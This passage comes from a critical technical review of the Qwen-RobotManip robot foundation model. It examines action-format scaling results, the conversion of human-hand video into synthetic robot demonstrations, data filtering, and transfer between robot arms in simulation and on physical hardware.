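- The fixed-place format uses the common vector, but records gripper movements relative to the gripper's initial pose.
- The full format uses the common vector and the camera-frame delta pose.

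For each format, the team trained models on 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the pretraining mixture, with each smaller set contained in the larger ones. It then measured how well each model predicted demonstrated movements in 154 tasks that were in none of the training sets, across 15 types of robot. It scored the predictions by mean squared error and kept each model's best result from any point in training.

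With both the fixed-place and the full format, error fell by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in data. With the raw format, error on gripper movements was much higher and fluctuated as the data grew. The full format had the lowest average error on these movements.

This supports giving each number a fixed place, but it is weaker evidence for the camera frame, because the fixed-place format without the camera frame also produced a log-linear curve. Alibaba Cloud writes that without both parts of the framework, more data gives "erratic or flat scaling curves". That describes the raw format's prediction errors but not the fixed-place format's.

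The "scaling law" rests on six points per curve. They cover a hundredfold range of data, and three of the six lie between 25% and 100% of the full dataset. The technical report gives no fitted slope and mentions no repeat runs. Several kinds of curve can look alike over this range. If each tenfold increase in data cut the error by 10%, the error would go from 1.00 to 0.90 to 0.81, while a straight line between the same endpoints would pass through 0.905 at the midpoint. Results could easily vary by more than that difference from one training run to another. The curves show that error kept falling up to the full dataset, but not how far it would fall with ten times more data.

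The team built the subsets by sampling tasks for each robot, so the larger sets contained more kinds of task as well as more hours. The improvement may come mainly from variety, so a laboratory should not expect the same curve from recording ten times as many hours of one task, such as putting cups on trays.

### From prediction error to completed tasks

A lower prediction error does not necessarily mean that the robot will perform better. A model that carries the cup to the right of the vase scores badly if the demonstrator went left, even though both routes work. An error of a few millimetres hardly affects the average but can make the robot miss when the gripper closes on a handle. The test also starts every prediction from a situation in a demonstration, whereas a robot has to continue from whatever situation it ends up in after its own mistakes.

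The team therefore fine-tuned the pretrained models for 80,000 steps on RoboTwin, the simulated two-arm benchmark, using only demonstrations from plain, unchanging scenes. It tested them in similar scenes (Easy) and in scenes with several visual and physical changes at once (Hard). On Hard, the full format's success rate rose steadily as pretraining data increased, reaching 50.2% under joint control and 56.6% under end-effector control. The other two formats improved less consistently. On Easy, no format clearly improved with more pretraining data, presumably because fine-tuning alone taught the models most of what those scenes required.

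The Hard results are the best evidence for the thesis, since they connect pretraining data to completed tasks. But the team reports that the full format beat the others at every amount of data, including 1%, so some of its advantage doesn't depend on having a lot of data. The format may simply be easier to learn during fine-tuning. If it made each additional hour of data more useful, the gap between formats would widen as the data grows. The technical report's text gives success rates only for the full dataset, and it doesn't include a baseline for each format with no robot pretraining. "Alignment unlocks scale" remains plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate it from the simpler claim that a better format improves results at any scale.

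### How much the camera frame adds

The team's largest figure for the camera frame comes from end-effector control. The full format scored 72.5% on Easy and 56.6% on Hard, against 49.0% and 33.0% for the fixed-place format, a gain of more than 23 points on each. The size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of control mode, as results from elsewhere in the same technical report make clear:

| Model | Joint control, Easy / Hard | End-effector control, Easy / Hard |
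|---|---|---|
| Full format, scaling experiment, all data | 68.1% / 50.2% | 72.5% / 56.6% |
| Fixed-place format, scaling experiment | lower than full format on Hard | 49.0% / 33.0% |
| Fixed-place format, early version trained on less data | 71.2% / 54.2% | not reported |
| Final base version | 73.2% / 62.6% | 74.0% / 60.8% |
| Final version with execution history | 84.7% / 69.4% | 85.0% / 64.0% |

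The 23-point gain is measured against the fixed-place format under end-effector control, where that format did worse than under joint control. In a separate experiment on prompts, an early model using the fixed-place format with joint control reached 54.2% on Hard, only 2.4 points below the full format's best result in the scaling experiment. The two experiments used different training data and settings, so the 2.4-point gap is no more exact than the 23-point gain. But it suggests that someone who only wants the highest score on a familiar arm could do nearly as well without the camera frame.

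The team also treats as significant that the full format did better under end-effector control than under joint control, while the other formats did worse. In the final models, end-effector control leads only on Easy, and only slightly. On Hard, joint control leads by 1.8 points in the base version and 5.4 in the version with execution history. The team also used joint control for RoboChallenge, the benchmark on physical robots. Still, the camera frame made end-effector control competitive when it had been a poor option. That matters most when moving to a different arm, where learned joint angles are of little use.

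Xie and colleagues provide a second test of the format, though not an independent one, since several of them work on the Qwen team. They pretrained models on the same kinds of robot data in different formats, then fine-tuned each in the same way. Their simulated test used plain RoboTwin scenes. Their physical test used an ALOHA with four tasks, such as folding a towel and unscrewing a pen, and 80 trials per model:

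| Robot pretraining | Best score in simulation | Successes on the physical ALOHA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 28 of 80 |
| Original formats, mixed | 37.7% | 41 of 80 |
| Original formats, robot named in the prompt | 39.4% | not tested |
| Original formats, separate output layer for each dataset | 36.8% | not tested |
| Camera frame | 48.0% | 62 of 80 |

In simulation, all three models pretrained on the original formats scored below the one with no robot pretraining. This suggests that incompatible data does harm, but the scores swing widely during fine-tuning. The camera-frame model scored 42.8% after 60,000 steps, 29.7% after 80,000 and 48.0% after 100,000. It finished 5.6 points ahead of the model with no robot pretraining, a much smaller gap than those swings, although it led at five of the six checkpoints.

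On the physical robot, the camera-frame model's lead over the model pretrained on mixed formats is large enough to take seriously. The camera-frame model also did somewhat better than π0.5, which succeeded in 56 of 80 trials. But pretraining on mixed formats still clearly beat no pretraining, as pretraining on unconverted data did for Qwen-VLA on the same type of robot. This test is therefore further evidence against the team's use of the word "prerequisite".

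## Turning videos of human hands into robot training data

Most of Qwen-RobotManip's training data was made from first-person videos of people using their hands. The Qwen team worked out how a gripper would have to move to do the same thing, and drew a robot over the hands. The shared action format that pools recordings from different robots can also hold these movements, which no robot made.

### Where the hours come from

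The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* lists the manipulation data for pretraining by type:

| Type of data | Hours |
|---|---|
| Robots with one arm | 3,808 |
| Robots with two arms | 6,744 |
| Mobile and humanoid robots | 868 |
| Egocentric video of human hands | 1,933 |
| Robot data synthesized from that video | 24,808 |
| Total | 38,161 |

InternData-A1 is the largest of the nine open robot datasets, with more than 3,600 hours of simulation. AgiBot World is second, followed by the two releases of RoboMIND with about 1,400 hours and RH20T with 1,100. The other five contribute between 29 and 600 hours each. These figures add up to about 10,560 hours, but the table lists 11,420 hours of robot data. The technical report doesn't explain the gap, which is almost exactly the size of the mobile and humanoid category.

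The team used three collections of egocentric video, which is filmed from the point of view of the person doing the task. For EgoDex (732 hours), people worked at tables wearing an Apple Vision Pro headset, which tracked their hand joints with several calibrated cameras. EgoVerse (954 hours) is more varied, with 2,087 people and 240 scenes in the full collection. VITRA (247 hours) starts from existing footage of kitchens and everyday activities, and software reconstructs the hands from the images. The hand positions are therefore probably more accurate in EgoDex than in VITRA.

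### The Stanford forerunners

The conversion method follows two papers from Stanford University. *Phantom* (Lepert, Fang and Bohg, 2025) trained robots without robot demonstrations. It erased the person's arm from each video frame, drew a robot arm in its place, and trained a separate model for each task on 250 to 350 edited videos. The robot picked up a book and put it in a container in 92% of 25 trials, and stacked two cups in 72%. Models trained on the unedited videos failed every trial.

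The conditions were favourable because demonstrators gripped everything between thumb and index finger, and a depth camera helped locate their hands. During the tests, software also drew a virtual robot over the real one to make the camera images match the training videos.

Lepert, Fang and Bohg (2025), in *Masquerade*, moved on to unscripted kitchen videos, using 675,000 frames, or about six hours at 30 frames a second. The videos had no depth measurements, so they didn't trust the estimated hand positions enough to use them as robot commands. They used the edited videos only to train the vision network, which had to predict where the gripper would appear in the picture. The robot learned its movements from 50 robot demonstrations per task. In unfamiliar kitchens it averaged 74% success, against 12% for the baselines. Success dropped steeply when they left the hands in the videos.

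The Qwen team applied the method to nearly 2,000 hours of video and used the estimated hand movements as training targets for the action expert. Accurate conversion from hand to gripper therefore matters more than it did in *Masquerade*.

### From a hand to a gripper

Each frame comes with 21 points on each hand, including the fingertips and the wrist. A parallel gripper has only two fingers, so the team merges the tips of the index and middle fingers into one virtual fingertip:

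virtual fingertip = 0.7 · index fingertip + 0.3 · middle fingertip

gripper position = ½ · (thumb tip + virtual fingertip)

gripper width = distance from thumb tip to virtual fingertip

Suppose a hand closes around the red cup with the three fingertips roughly in a line, the index finger 6 centimetres from the thumb and the middle finger 7. The virtual fingertip is then 6.3 centimetres from the thumb, so the gripper opens by that distance and is centred 3.15 centimetres from the thumb. A Franka Panda can do this because its gripper opens to 8 centimetres, but the small WidowX arm's gripper opens only to 5.5.

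The gripper also needs an orientation. The team builds it from the line between the gripper's two fingers and the direction d from the wrist to the virtual fingertip:

z = s · (thumb tip − virtual fingertip) / width

y = (z × d) / |z × d|

x = y × z

The cross product × gives a direction perpendicular to both inputs, so y points out of the flat side of the gripper. The x axis is the wrist-to-fingertip direction with any part along z removed, and it points the way the gripper reaches forward. The sign s is +1 for a right hand and −1 for a left hand, so both hands produce the same kind of gripper pose.

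The formula fails when the fingertips meet, because the line between them no longer has a reliable direction. *Ego2Robot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the pipeline that several members of the Qwen team helped build. That version keeps the last reliable orientation when the width falls below 1 centimetre, so if a person turned a thin key between thumb and finger, the converted gripper might not turn at all.

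Hand estimates also jitter from frame to frame. The team smooths positions and widths with a Savitzky–Golay filter, which fits a simple curve to a short moving stretch of the recording. In the later version, the stretch is at most 21 frames, or 0.7 seconds at 30 frames a second. The team smooths orientations with a weighted average over neighbouring frames.

Finally, people move their hands much faster than operators move robots, so the team slows EgoDex by a factor of about 1.7, EgoVerse by 2.2 and VITRA by 4. The team calls this "frame subsampling" in its technical report, but dropping frames would speed up the motion, because the hand would move further between frames. The stated factors make sense if the team instead spreads the same frames over a longer time.

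### Putting the robot in the picture

The segmentation model SAM 3 marks the pixels of the person's arm. A second program, ProPainter, removes them and fills the hole, using the motion in the video to find what was behind the arm. The resulting video shows the cup rising from the table with no arm in view.

The team then has to choose where to put the robot's base, since a person's hand has no fixed base. A program tries positions on a grid around the hand's path. For each one, it tests whether the robot could reach the hand's poses in frames where the hand was at the extremes of its movement. This test uses inverse kinematics, the calculation of joint angles that put the gripper in a given pose. The program keeps the base position from which the robot can reach the most poses.

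In the version Wang and colleagues describe, the grid contains 11,025 combinations of position and orientation for each arm. The score also favours bases from which the robot works at about 65% of its full reach. Working at 75% is penalised as heavily as being unable to reach half of the test poses. The program then takes the five best bases for each arm and checks all 25 pairs, since two arms that work well separately may get in each other's way.

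With the base fixed, the program calculates joint angles for every frame and renders the robot in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. It combines this picture with the cleaned video by comparing distances at each pixel:

final pixel = robot, if the robot is at least as close to the camera as the scene; otherwise background

The simulator provides the robot's distance from the camera, and a depth-estimation model provides the scene's. Comparing the two allows a gripper to be partly hidden behind the cup it is holding. Wang and colleagues apply this comparison only to the gripper. They always draw the rest of the arm in front, reasoning that it lies between the camera and the work area. If the person had reached behind a cereal box, the robot's forearm would appear in front of the box.

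The team repeats the process for 15 two-armed robots, each built from two copies of a different arm. The arms' reach ranges from 79 centimetres for the WidowX to 163 centimetres for the UR10e. Because the camera-frame format does not depend on where the robot's base is, all 15 versions of a video have essentially the same gripper movements as training targets, although the pictures and joint angles differ.

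### What the conversion loses

According to the technical report, converting hands to grippers is approximate and erasing the arms leaves artifacts, both of which limit the quality of the synthesized data. Wang and colleagues add that the conversion discards individual finger movements and that the artifacts may be worst under heavy occlusion or complex lighting.

Inpainting artifacts may matter less than they appear to. *Phantom* (Lepert et al.) tested a robot on a sweeping task in an unfamiliar room. The robot succeeded in 84% of trials with good inpainting, 76% with a crude method that left visible traces, and 60% when the arm was blacked out instead of inpainted.

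Differences in how hands and grippers work are harder to fix. Lepert and colleagues noted that the method works only if the robot can follow the person's strategy. The robot's arm may hit something the person's arm avoided, and an object that stayed put in soft fingers may slip in metal ones. The video also doesn't record force. In the converted video, the cup rises because a person lifted it, even if the drawn gripper couldn't have held it.

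Wang and colleagues' checks catch only some of these problems. The researchers reject frames in which the robot collides with itself or its gripper ends up 5 centimetres or more from the intended position. They also use a vision-language model to check whether the finished video matches its description. But a gripper 4 centimetres off target can pass the position check, even though it would miss a cup's handle on a real table.

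### Cleaning the recordings

Real robot recordings contain faults too, so the Qwen team ran five filters on the recorded positions and commands.

The first filter detects sudden jumps. It compares each signal with a smoothed copy and flags a frame if the difference is large and the signal accelerates abruptly. Requiring both conditions avoids flagging slow drift. In InternData-A1, the jumps came from simulated collisions, for instance when a gripper hit a rigid object. The team discarded those episodes entirely.

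The second filter compares commands with the movements that followed. The software finds the time shift that best aligns the two signals, then measures how often they change in the same direction. Unrelated signals would agree about half the time, and the team usually set the minimum between 60% and 70%. This low threshold still eliminated 81% of the episodes from UR arms in RoboMIND, a dataset that *RoboMIND* (2024) describes as 107,000 demonstrations of 479 tasks, all recorded under a unified standard. The team says unsynchronized clocks and lost data packets typically cause such failures. A constant delay alone would not explain them, because the software corrects for it before comparing the signals.

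A third filter removes extreme values. Training rescales each number so that its 1st percentile becomes −1 and its 99th becomes 1. A faulty reading far outside that range would become a huge training target. The permitted range is

q₁ − α(q₉₉ − q₁) to q₉₉ + α(q₉₉ − q₁)

where q₁ and q₉₉ are the two percentiles. With α = 3, the value Wang and colleagues use, a joint that normally moves between −1 and 1 radian could read anything from −7 to 7. The filter therefore catches broken readings and leaves unusual movements alone. The team exempts grippers, whose readings cluster at open and closed.

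The last two filters mostly repair data. One calculates the gripper's pose from the joint angles and compares it with the logged pose. This exposes different definitions of the gripper's position, as well as two-armed recordings that measure each gripper's pose from its own arm's shoulder. The other filter rotates every dataset's axes so that the first axis points forward from the robot.

Three further checks compare the numbers with the video and the instruction:

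- A vision-language model examines short segments to see whether the robot does what the instruction describes. When it finds a mismatch or is unsure, several models vote.
- Software draws the robot's outline from its recorded joint angles and compares it with the robot in the picture. A poor overlap means that the video and the joint data do not belong together, or that the camera's recorded position is wrong.
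- An image check removes black, corrupted and blurred frames, along with long stretches in which nothing happens. It keeps the moments when a gripper closes, which can look almost static but decide whether the robot picks up the cup.

The team's ablations do not measure how much this cleaning improves the model, so it is unclear which filters are worth the effort. For fine-tuning, the team turned the filters off and used all the demonstrations, which may be reasonable for a small dataset from one robot.

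### What "38,100 hours" amounts to

Synthetic copies of the egocentric video make up 24,808 of the corpus's 38,161 hours, or about 65%. That is an average of 1,654 hours for each of the 15 robots. The synthetic total would be about 29,000 hours if all the video had been converted successfully for every robot. One minute of a person putting cups on trays can add up to 16 minutes to the corpus, counting the original video and a version for each robot.

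Without the copies, 13,353 hours remain. More than 3,600 of those are simulated robot data, so people and physical robots produced roughly 9,700 hours, about a quarter of the headline figure.

Even the synthetic total depends on how strict the filtering is. Wang and colleagues started from almost the same video, with seven hours added, and had 18,561 hours left after their quality checks, a quarter less than the Qwen team reported in June.

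Alibaba Cloud calls the synthesized data "the primary scaling engine". The copies give the model more robots and more varied pictures to learn from, but no tasks, rooms or ways of picking up a cup beyond those in the original 1,933 hours.

### Does converting the video help?

The Qwen team tested the synthesized data by pretraining three models at reduced scale. One used only robot data. In the other two, 30% of the data came from egocentric video, either raw or converted. All three trained for the same number of steps and had the same fine-tuning, so the models with video saw less robot data. The table gives success rates in per cent, using end-effector control on RoboTwin:

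| Test | Robot data only | With raw video | With converted video | Gain from raw video | Further gain from conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin Easy | 72.9 | 73.4 | 74.2 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| RoboTwin Hard | 54.7 | 55.0 | 58.7 | +0.3 | +3.7 |
| RoboTwin, clutter only | 57.2 | 59.2 | 58.1 | +2.0 | −1.1 |
| RoboTwin, table height only | 67.8 | 70.2 | 71.0 | +2.4 | +0.8 |
| LIBERO-Plus, overall | 87.1 | 88.4 | 89.0 | +1.3 | +0.6 |
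| LIBERO-Plus, camera viewpoint | 72.8 | 77.7 | 80.0 | +4.9 | +2.3 |
| LIBERO-Plus, sensor noise | 95.4 | 97.3 | 96.6 | +1.9 | −0.7 |

Nearly all the improvement on RoboTwin Hard comes from the conversion, while about two thirds of the improvement on LIBERO-Plus comes from adding the raw video. LIBERO-Plus scores improve most under new camera viewpoints, and most of that gain also comes from the raw video, presumably because the camera moves with the person's head and records objects from many angles.

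The technical report describes a steady improvement from robot data to raw video to converted video. The overall scores follow that pattern, but the rows for clutter and sensor noise do not. Wang and colleagues tested each RoboTwin setting with 50 trials on each of 50 tasks, so chance would typically shift the difference between two scores by about 1.4 points. By that measure, the 3.7-point gain from conversion on Hard is probably real, and most of the other RoboTwin differences are too small to interpret. A second pretraining run could shift the scores further.

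The ablation also changes two things at once, since the converted video replaces a human hand with a robot and does so with 15 different robots. Wang and colleagues separated the two by pretraining models on video alone, with no robot data. They then fine-tuned the models on RoboTwin's plain scenes and tested them in randomized ones:

| Pretraining data | Approximate hours | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
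| Raw video | 1,940 | 28.1% |
| Converted to one robot | 1,237 | 31.7% |
| Converted to 15 robots | 18,561 | 33.5% |
| Converted to 15 robots, plus raw video | 20,501 | 37.3% |

Drawing a single robot over the hands added 3.6 points, even though filtering left fewer hours of video. Going from one robot to 15 multiplied the hours by 15 but added only 1.8 points. Restoring the raw video, which had a tenth as many hours, added twice as many points. Counting each copied hour as a full hour of data therefore overstates its value.

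This experiment doesn't test what the extra hours would do in a longer training run. Each model trained on only about 19 million frames, while even the one-robot dataset contains some 134 million at 30 frames a second, so the comparison measures the variety of the data more than its quantity.

A model that Wang and colleagues pretrained only on robot data, about 6,565 hours of it, scored 50.9% on the same randomized test, well above the best video-only model. An equal mix of converted video and robot data raised the score to 53.5%, but three parts video to one part robot data lowered it to 49.2%. The video-heavy mix did best on seven tabletop tasks from EBench, another simulated benchmark, where the camera sits higher, closer to a person's view. It scored 51.7% there, against 39.6% for robot data alone. The best proportion evidently depends on the test. Qwen-RobotManip's corpus has about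 2.2 hours of converted video for each hour of robot data, though the technical report doesn't state how often training drew on each.

Wang and colleagues also used the conversion to train a physical two-armed robot on five tasks. For each task, they recorded 20 ordinary demonstrations and filmed people handling the objects for about seven minutes. A model that used converted video in both pretraining and fine-tuning scored 14 points higher at putting blocks in a drawer and 13 points higher at inserting screws than one that used only robot data in both stages. The tests gave credit for partial completion. This may be the most practical use of the method for a laboratory with one robot and little time, although the comparison did not include a model fine-tuned on the unconverted videos.

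### How open the data is

TechNode's description of "fully open-source data" applies only to the manipulation data used for pretraining. The team says it assembled this data "without any proprietary data collection", and nothing in the list of sources contradicts this.

The image-and-text data, which is partly proprietary, consists of roughly 28 million examples and makes up a tenth of the training mixture. Removing all of it lowered the model's success rate on RoboTwin Hard from 62.6% to 54.4%. The team did not test removing only the proprietary part.

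The claim does not cover fine-tuning either. For its main tests on a physical ALOHA robot, the team used 22.9 hours of demonstrations from that platform.

The team concludes that the data barrier for such models "may be lower than commonly assumed". This is fair for manipulation data, since another laboratory could start from the same open recordings and build a similar conversion from existing tools. It would still need a substitute for the proprietary image-and-text data, and the published experiments don't show how much the substitution would reduce performance.

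## Which robots it can control, and transfer from one arm to another

Alibaba Cloud writes that converting human videos yields demonstrations "across 15 robot embodiments". The Qwen team made these by drawing robots over the human hands, and it reports physical tests on only four kinds of robot. The pretraining recordings come from a longer and partly different list of robots, so a robot can appear in the project's documents without any evidence that the model can control it.

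The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* names these robots:

| Robot | Real recordings in pretraining | Rendered over human hands | Physical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgileX ALOHA (Cobot Magic) | yes | yes | yes |
| ARX arms | yes | yes (L5) | yes |
| UR5 and UR5e | yes | yes (UR5e) | yes (UR5) |
| Franka arms | yes | yes (Panda and FR3) | yes |
| WidowX, Kuka | yes | yes | no |
| Google Robot, Flexiv, Realman, AgiBot G1, Galaxea, Unitree G1, Tien Kung and others | yes | no | no |
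| UR10e, xArm7, Sawyer, Kinova Gen3, Jaco, ViperX, Piper, YAM | not listed by name | yes | no |

A "yes" for real recordings can mean very different amounts of data. DROID alone supplies about 500 hours from Franka arms, while the team discarded most of the UR episodes in RoboMIND. Some recordings filed under AgileX may come from an arm that the team lists separately as the Piper because, according to AgileX Robotics' *What Is Mobile ALOHA?*, the Cobot Magic has six-joint PiPER arms.

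The team ran its physical trials on the AgileX and ARX robots, and the UR5 and Franka results come only from RoboChallenge. In every physical test, the fine-tuning data included demonstrations from the same type of robot. These tests are evidence that the model can work on all four robots after fine-tuning, but not that it works without fine-tuning.

The action format has slots for the joints of a multi-fingered hand, but the technical report describes no test with such a hand. Some of the robot recordings show dexterous manipulation, though the team kept only gripper recordings from AgiBot World. The synthesized data shows only grippers, so it leaves the hand slots empty.

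### Swapping the arm in simulation

If the action format makes skills independent of the arm used in training, the model should be able to control a new arm without new demonstrations. The team built RoboTwin-XE, a variant of the RoboTwin simulation, to test this. They fine-tuned the model only on demonstrations from the simulated AgileX robot in plain scenes, then replaced that robot with a pair of ARX-X5, UR5 or Franka Panda arms and ran the tasks in RoboTwin's randomized Hard scenes.

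The team kept everything else as similar as it could. The grippers start in the same poses, the head and wrist cameras keep the same positions, and the scenes and random changes are identical for every robot. The simulator also supplies exact camera calibration, which a real laboratory would have to measure. The remaining differences are that the new arm looks different in the images, needs different joint angles to put its gripper in the same place, and may sometimes be unable to reach that place.

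The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Model and control mode | ARX-X5 | UR5 | Franka Panda | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-RobotManip, end-effector control | 42.9 | 22.8 | 5.9 | 23.9 |
| Qwen-RobotManip, joint control | 37.6 | 4.1 | 1.8 | 14.5 |
| π0.5, end-effector control | 11.5 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 7.5 |
| π0.5, joint control | 24.6 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 9.2 |

On the AgileX robot, the base version of Qwen-RobotManip scored 60.8% in Hard scenes under end-effector control. When transferred to other robots, it reached about 70% of that score on the ARX arms, a little under 40% on the UR5 arms and about 10% on the Franka arms.

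The team writes that joint commands "produce near-random behavior on unseen morphologies". That description fits the UR5 and the Franka but not the ARX, where joint control scored only 5.3 points below end-effector control. The UR5 accounts for about two thirds of the average gain from end-effector control.

The team also treats the results as validation of the camera-frame delta pose, but the test provides only limited evidence for it. The rise from 14.5% to 23.9% reflects a switch from joint control to end-effector control, and any end-effector format would avoid sending AgileX joint angles to a differently built arm. π0.5 also improved on the UR5, from 2.2% to 10.0%, when the team switched it to end-effector control. The team reports no RoboTwin-XE run with end-effector movements measured along other axes, which would be needed to isolate the effect of the camera frame.

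### Why the ARX did best and the Franka worst

The team attributes the order to how closely each arm resembles the AgileX robot. The ARX arm looks much like the AgileX arm and also has six joints and a similar reach. The UR5 has six joints too, but they are arranged differently and the arm looks different. The Franka has a seventh joint and, according to the team, a longer reach.

Changing the arm changes the model's input, even though the model commands only the gripper and software works out the joint angles. The new arm appears in the camera images, and its joint angles are part of the state that the model receives. With the Franka, that state includes a value for a seventh joint, which was empty in every AgileX demonstration.

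The arms also suit different ways of grasping. *RoboTwin 2.0* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025), the paper describing the simulator, gives the example of a can, which a Franka typically picks up from above and the less flexible Piper from the side. RoboTwin's program for generating demonstrations therefore tries many candidate grasps and favours directions that the arm can reach easily. A model fine-tuned on one robot has learned that robot's grasps. If it directs a Franka to approach the can from the side, the format will convey the movement accurately, but the arm may have to bend into an awkward position to follow it.

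The ARX is similar enough to AgileX's Cobot Magic to explain why even joint control works on it. According to *LM-X* (2026), which describes a robot model trained on data from both machines, the Cobot Magic's kinematic structure differs from a two-armed ARX robot's at only two joints. Much of what Qwen-RobotManip learned about AgileX joint angles should therefore carry over.

Reach is a weaker explanation for the Franka's low score, because the UR5 has nearly the same nominal reach and scored almost four times as high. The Franka does reach farther than the PiPER. Its working radius is about 85 centimetres, according to *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (2026), while *About AgileX*, a page from the distributor Autodiscovery, lists 62.6 centimetres for the PiPER.

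The number of joints cannot fully explain how well a model transfers between arms either. In RoboTwin, only the Franka has seven joints per arm, while the AgileX, ARX, UR5 and Piper have six (*CrossSafe*, 2026). In *PointPilot*, Fang, Tian and colleagues (2026) moved X-VLA, another vision-language-action model, from RoboTwin's AgileX robot to ARX and Piper arms that were not in its training data. On the seven tasks that all three robots could attempt, with 100 trials each, X-VLA succeeded 90% of the time on the AgileX robot, 71% on the ARX and 25% on the Piper. The Piper has the same number of joints as the AgileX arm but looks less like it, and Fang and colleagues suspect that appearance caused much of the drop.

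Their own model's results support that reading. The model predicts how points on the gripper or the held object should move through space, and a fixed geometric calculation turns those points into gripper poses. It scored 88%, 77% and 71% on the same tasks. The Piper arms could evidently do most of them, so X-VLA's failures there came mainly from the model, not the hardware.

RoboTwin-XE has no comparable check for the Franka. Fang and colleagues point out that some RoboTwin tasks are incompatible with some robots, and the Qwen team does not report how often a conventional motion planner could complete the RoboTwin-XE tasks with each arm. Part of the gap between 5.9% and 60.8% may therefore come from scenes in which a pair of Frankas could not have succeeded from where they were placed.

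Three robots are also a very small sample for inferring a pattern. *SkelWAM* (2026) describes a later model built for this kind of transfer and reports a different test on ten target robots. The model succeeded in 43.3% of 1,000 trials, against 7.1% for the next-best method. On seven-joint arms, its success rates ranged from 19% to 62%. The tasks differ, so these scores are little help in judging how it would compare with Qwen-RobotManip, but the spread suggests that a seventh joint doesn't necessarily prevent transfer.

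### "Unseen" robots and "3.2 times" π0.5

In RoboTwin-XE, a policy fine-tuned only on AgileX data controls three other arms. The team describes the policy as "trained exclusively on AgileX" and the arms as "unseen embodiments", but the pretraining data contains real recordings of Franka, UR5 and ARX arms, and the synthesized videos show a Panda, a UR5e and an ARX-L5. The exact ARX-X5 model may be new to Qwen-RobotManip, but the ARX family is not. The test therefore shows whether the model can control an arm without fine-tuning demonstrations for it, but not how it would perform on an arm absent from all its training data.

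Oddly, the Franka did worst of the three, although it is probably the best represented in the real recordings used for pretraining. One possible reason is that many of those recordings, including all of DROID, show a single arm, while RoboTwin-XE uses a pair. Another is that fine-tuning on AgileX data alone weakened what the model had learned about other robots. Keeping some Franka recordings in the fine-tuning data would help distinguish between these explanations.

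The headline comparison with π0.5 also uses that model's weaker control mode. The technical report gives Qwen-RobotManip 3.2 times the success rate of π0.5, which Alibaba Cloud rounds to "3× next best". Both figures use π0.5's end-effector mode, which averaged 7.5%. Under joint control π0.5 averaged 9.2%, which lowers the ratio to 2.6. Someone choosing between the two models would run each in its better mode, so 2.6 is the fairer number. That is still a large lead, though the "next best" model was the only rival in the test.

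Qwen-RobotManip's lead over π0.5 varies by robot. With each model in its better mode on each robot, Qwen-RobotManip's success rate is 1.7 times that of π0.5 on the ARX and 2.3 times on the UR5. On the Franka it is more than five times as high, but both rates, 5.9% and 1.1%, are too low to be useful.

### From a CobotMagic to an ARX

The physical transfer test is less demanding, and its results are better. The team fine-tuned a single model on 6,000 demonstrations from its AgileX robot, which it calls CobotMagic, and 130 from a two-armed ARX robot. It then tested the ARX on four tasks that none of the 130 demonstrations covered. The CobotMagic data included related skills, such as stacking and collecting objects, but not identical tasks. The model therefore had to combine those skills with what it had learned from the ARX demonstrations.

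The team compared the full action format with the two simpler formats from its data-scaling experiment:

| Format | Stack two plates | Stack blocks | Put fruit on the pink plate | Put paper balls in a bucket | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full format | 3/10 | 5/10 | 7/10 | 7/10 | 22/40 (55.0%) |
| Fixed places, no camera frame | 0/10 | 0/10 | 5/10 | 0/10 | 5/40 (12.5%) |
| Raw numbers, no fixed places | 0/10 | 0/10 | 3/10 | 0/10 | 3/40 (7.5%) |

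With ten trials per task, the individual scores are rough. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 11% to 60%. But the overall gap of 17 successes in 40 trials is much too large to explain by chance in the trials.

The simpler formats succeeded only on the fruit task, which may also be the task closest to the ARX demonstrations. The team's separate few-shot test on the ARX also used 130 demonstrations, possibly the same ones, and 20 of those were for a task that involved placing fruit. On the other three tasks, the full format succeeded in 15 of 30 trials and the simpler formats in none of 60.

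This is better evidence for the camera frame than RoboTwin-XE, because the team changed the format and kept the robot and tasks the same. That holds only if the three versions had equivalent pretraining, which the technical report does not state explicitly for this experiment.

It is less clear how much the CobotMagic data improved the ARX's performance, because the team did not test a model fine-tuned on the 130 ARX demonstrations alone. The pretraining data includes many examples of robots picking things up and putting them down, so such a model might have managed some of the four tasks. The team also did not test any other company's model on these tasks.

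The choice of robots also favoured transfer. According to *LM-X*, the CobotMagic and the ARX differ at only two joints, although Alibaba Cloud describes the transfer as "across kinematically different embodiments". The ARX was also the easiest target in simulation. A laboratory that already has thousands of CobotMagic demonstrations can reasonably hope to reuse many of them if it buys an ARX. The simulated results suggest that it should plan on recording new ones for a pair of Frankas.

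## Adapting from the robot's own recent movements

A laboratory with a new arm can record demonstrations on it and fine-tune Qwen-RobotManip again. The Qwen team also built a version that is meant to adjust while it works, without further training. This context version receives recent camera images, robot states and commands from the current attempt at a task, called an episode. These inputs change its output while its weights stay fixed, much as a few worked examples in a prompt change a language model's output.

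### The structured prompt

Both the base and context versions also receive a short written description that stays the same throughout the episode. Its five fields are the robot's name, the instruction, a speed, a frame rate, and whether the camera is on the arm's side or the opposite side.

The frame rate matters because a single image doesn't show how much time separates two commands. A gripper moving at 30 centimetres a second travels 1 centimetre between commands at 30 frames a second and 2 centimetres at 15. The camera field helps distinguish the robot's left arm from its right, since a camera facing the robot shows its left arm on the right of the picture.

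The speed field gives the episode's length in time steps, grouped into bins of 500. At 30 frames a second, a value of 1,000 means about 33 seconds. During training, the value comes from the recording. On a working robot, the length isn't known in advance, so the value serves as a request for a certain pace. Physical Intelligence uses the same field and bins in the model described in *π0.7* (2026). At test time, its researchers set the value to the 15th percentile of the task's episode lengths to request a faster pace than that of most demonstrations.

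In training, the Qwen team drops the robot's name, the speed and the frame rate with a probability of 15%, so that the model still works when a user leaves them out. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* doesn't specify whether the three are dropped together or separately. If each is dropped independently, about 61% of the training samples contain all three.

### From past movements to tokens

The team stores history in context chunks. Each chunk contains the camera images and robot state from the start of a past cycle, and the commands the arm then carried out.

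The past images go in front of the current ones and through the same image encoder. A note added to the instruction gives the number of images, which helps the backbone match each image to its moment. Two small networks convert the rest into tokens of the backbone's width:

state token = N_s(state) + time label

action tokens = N_a(all commands in the chunk) + time label + place labels

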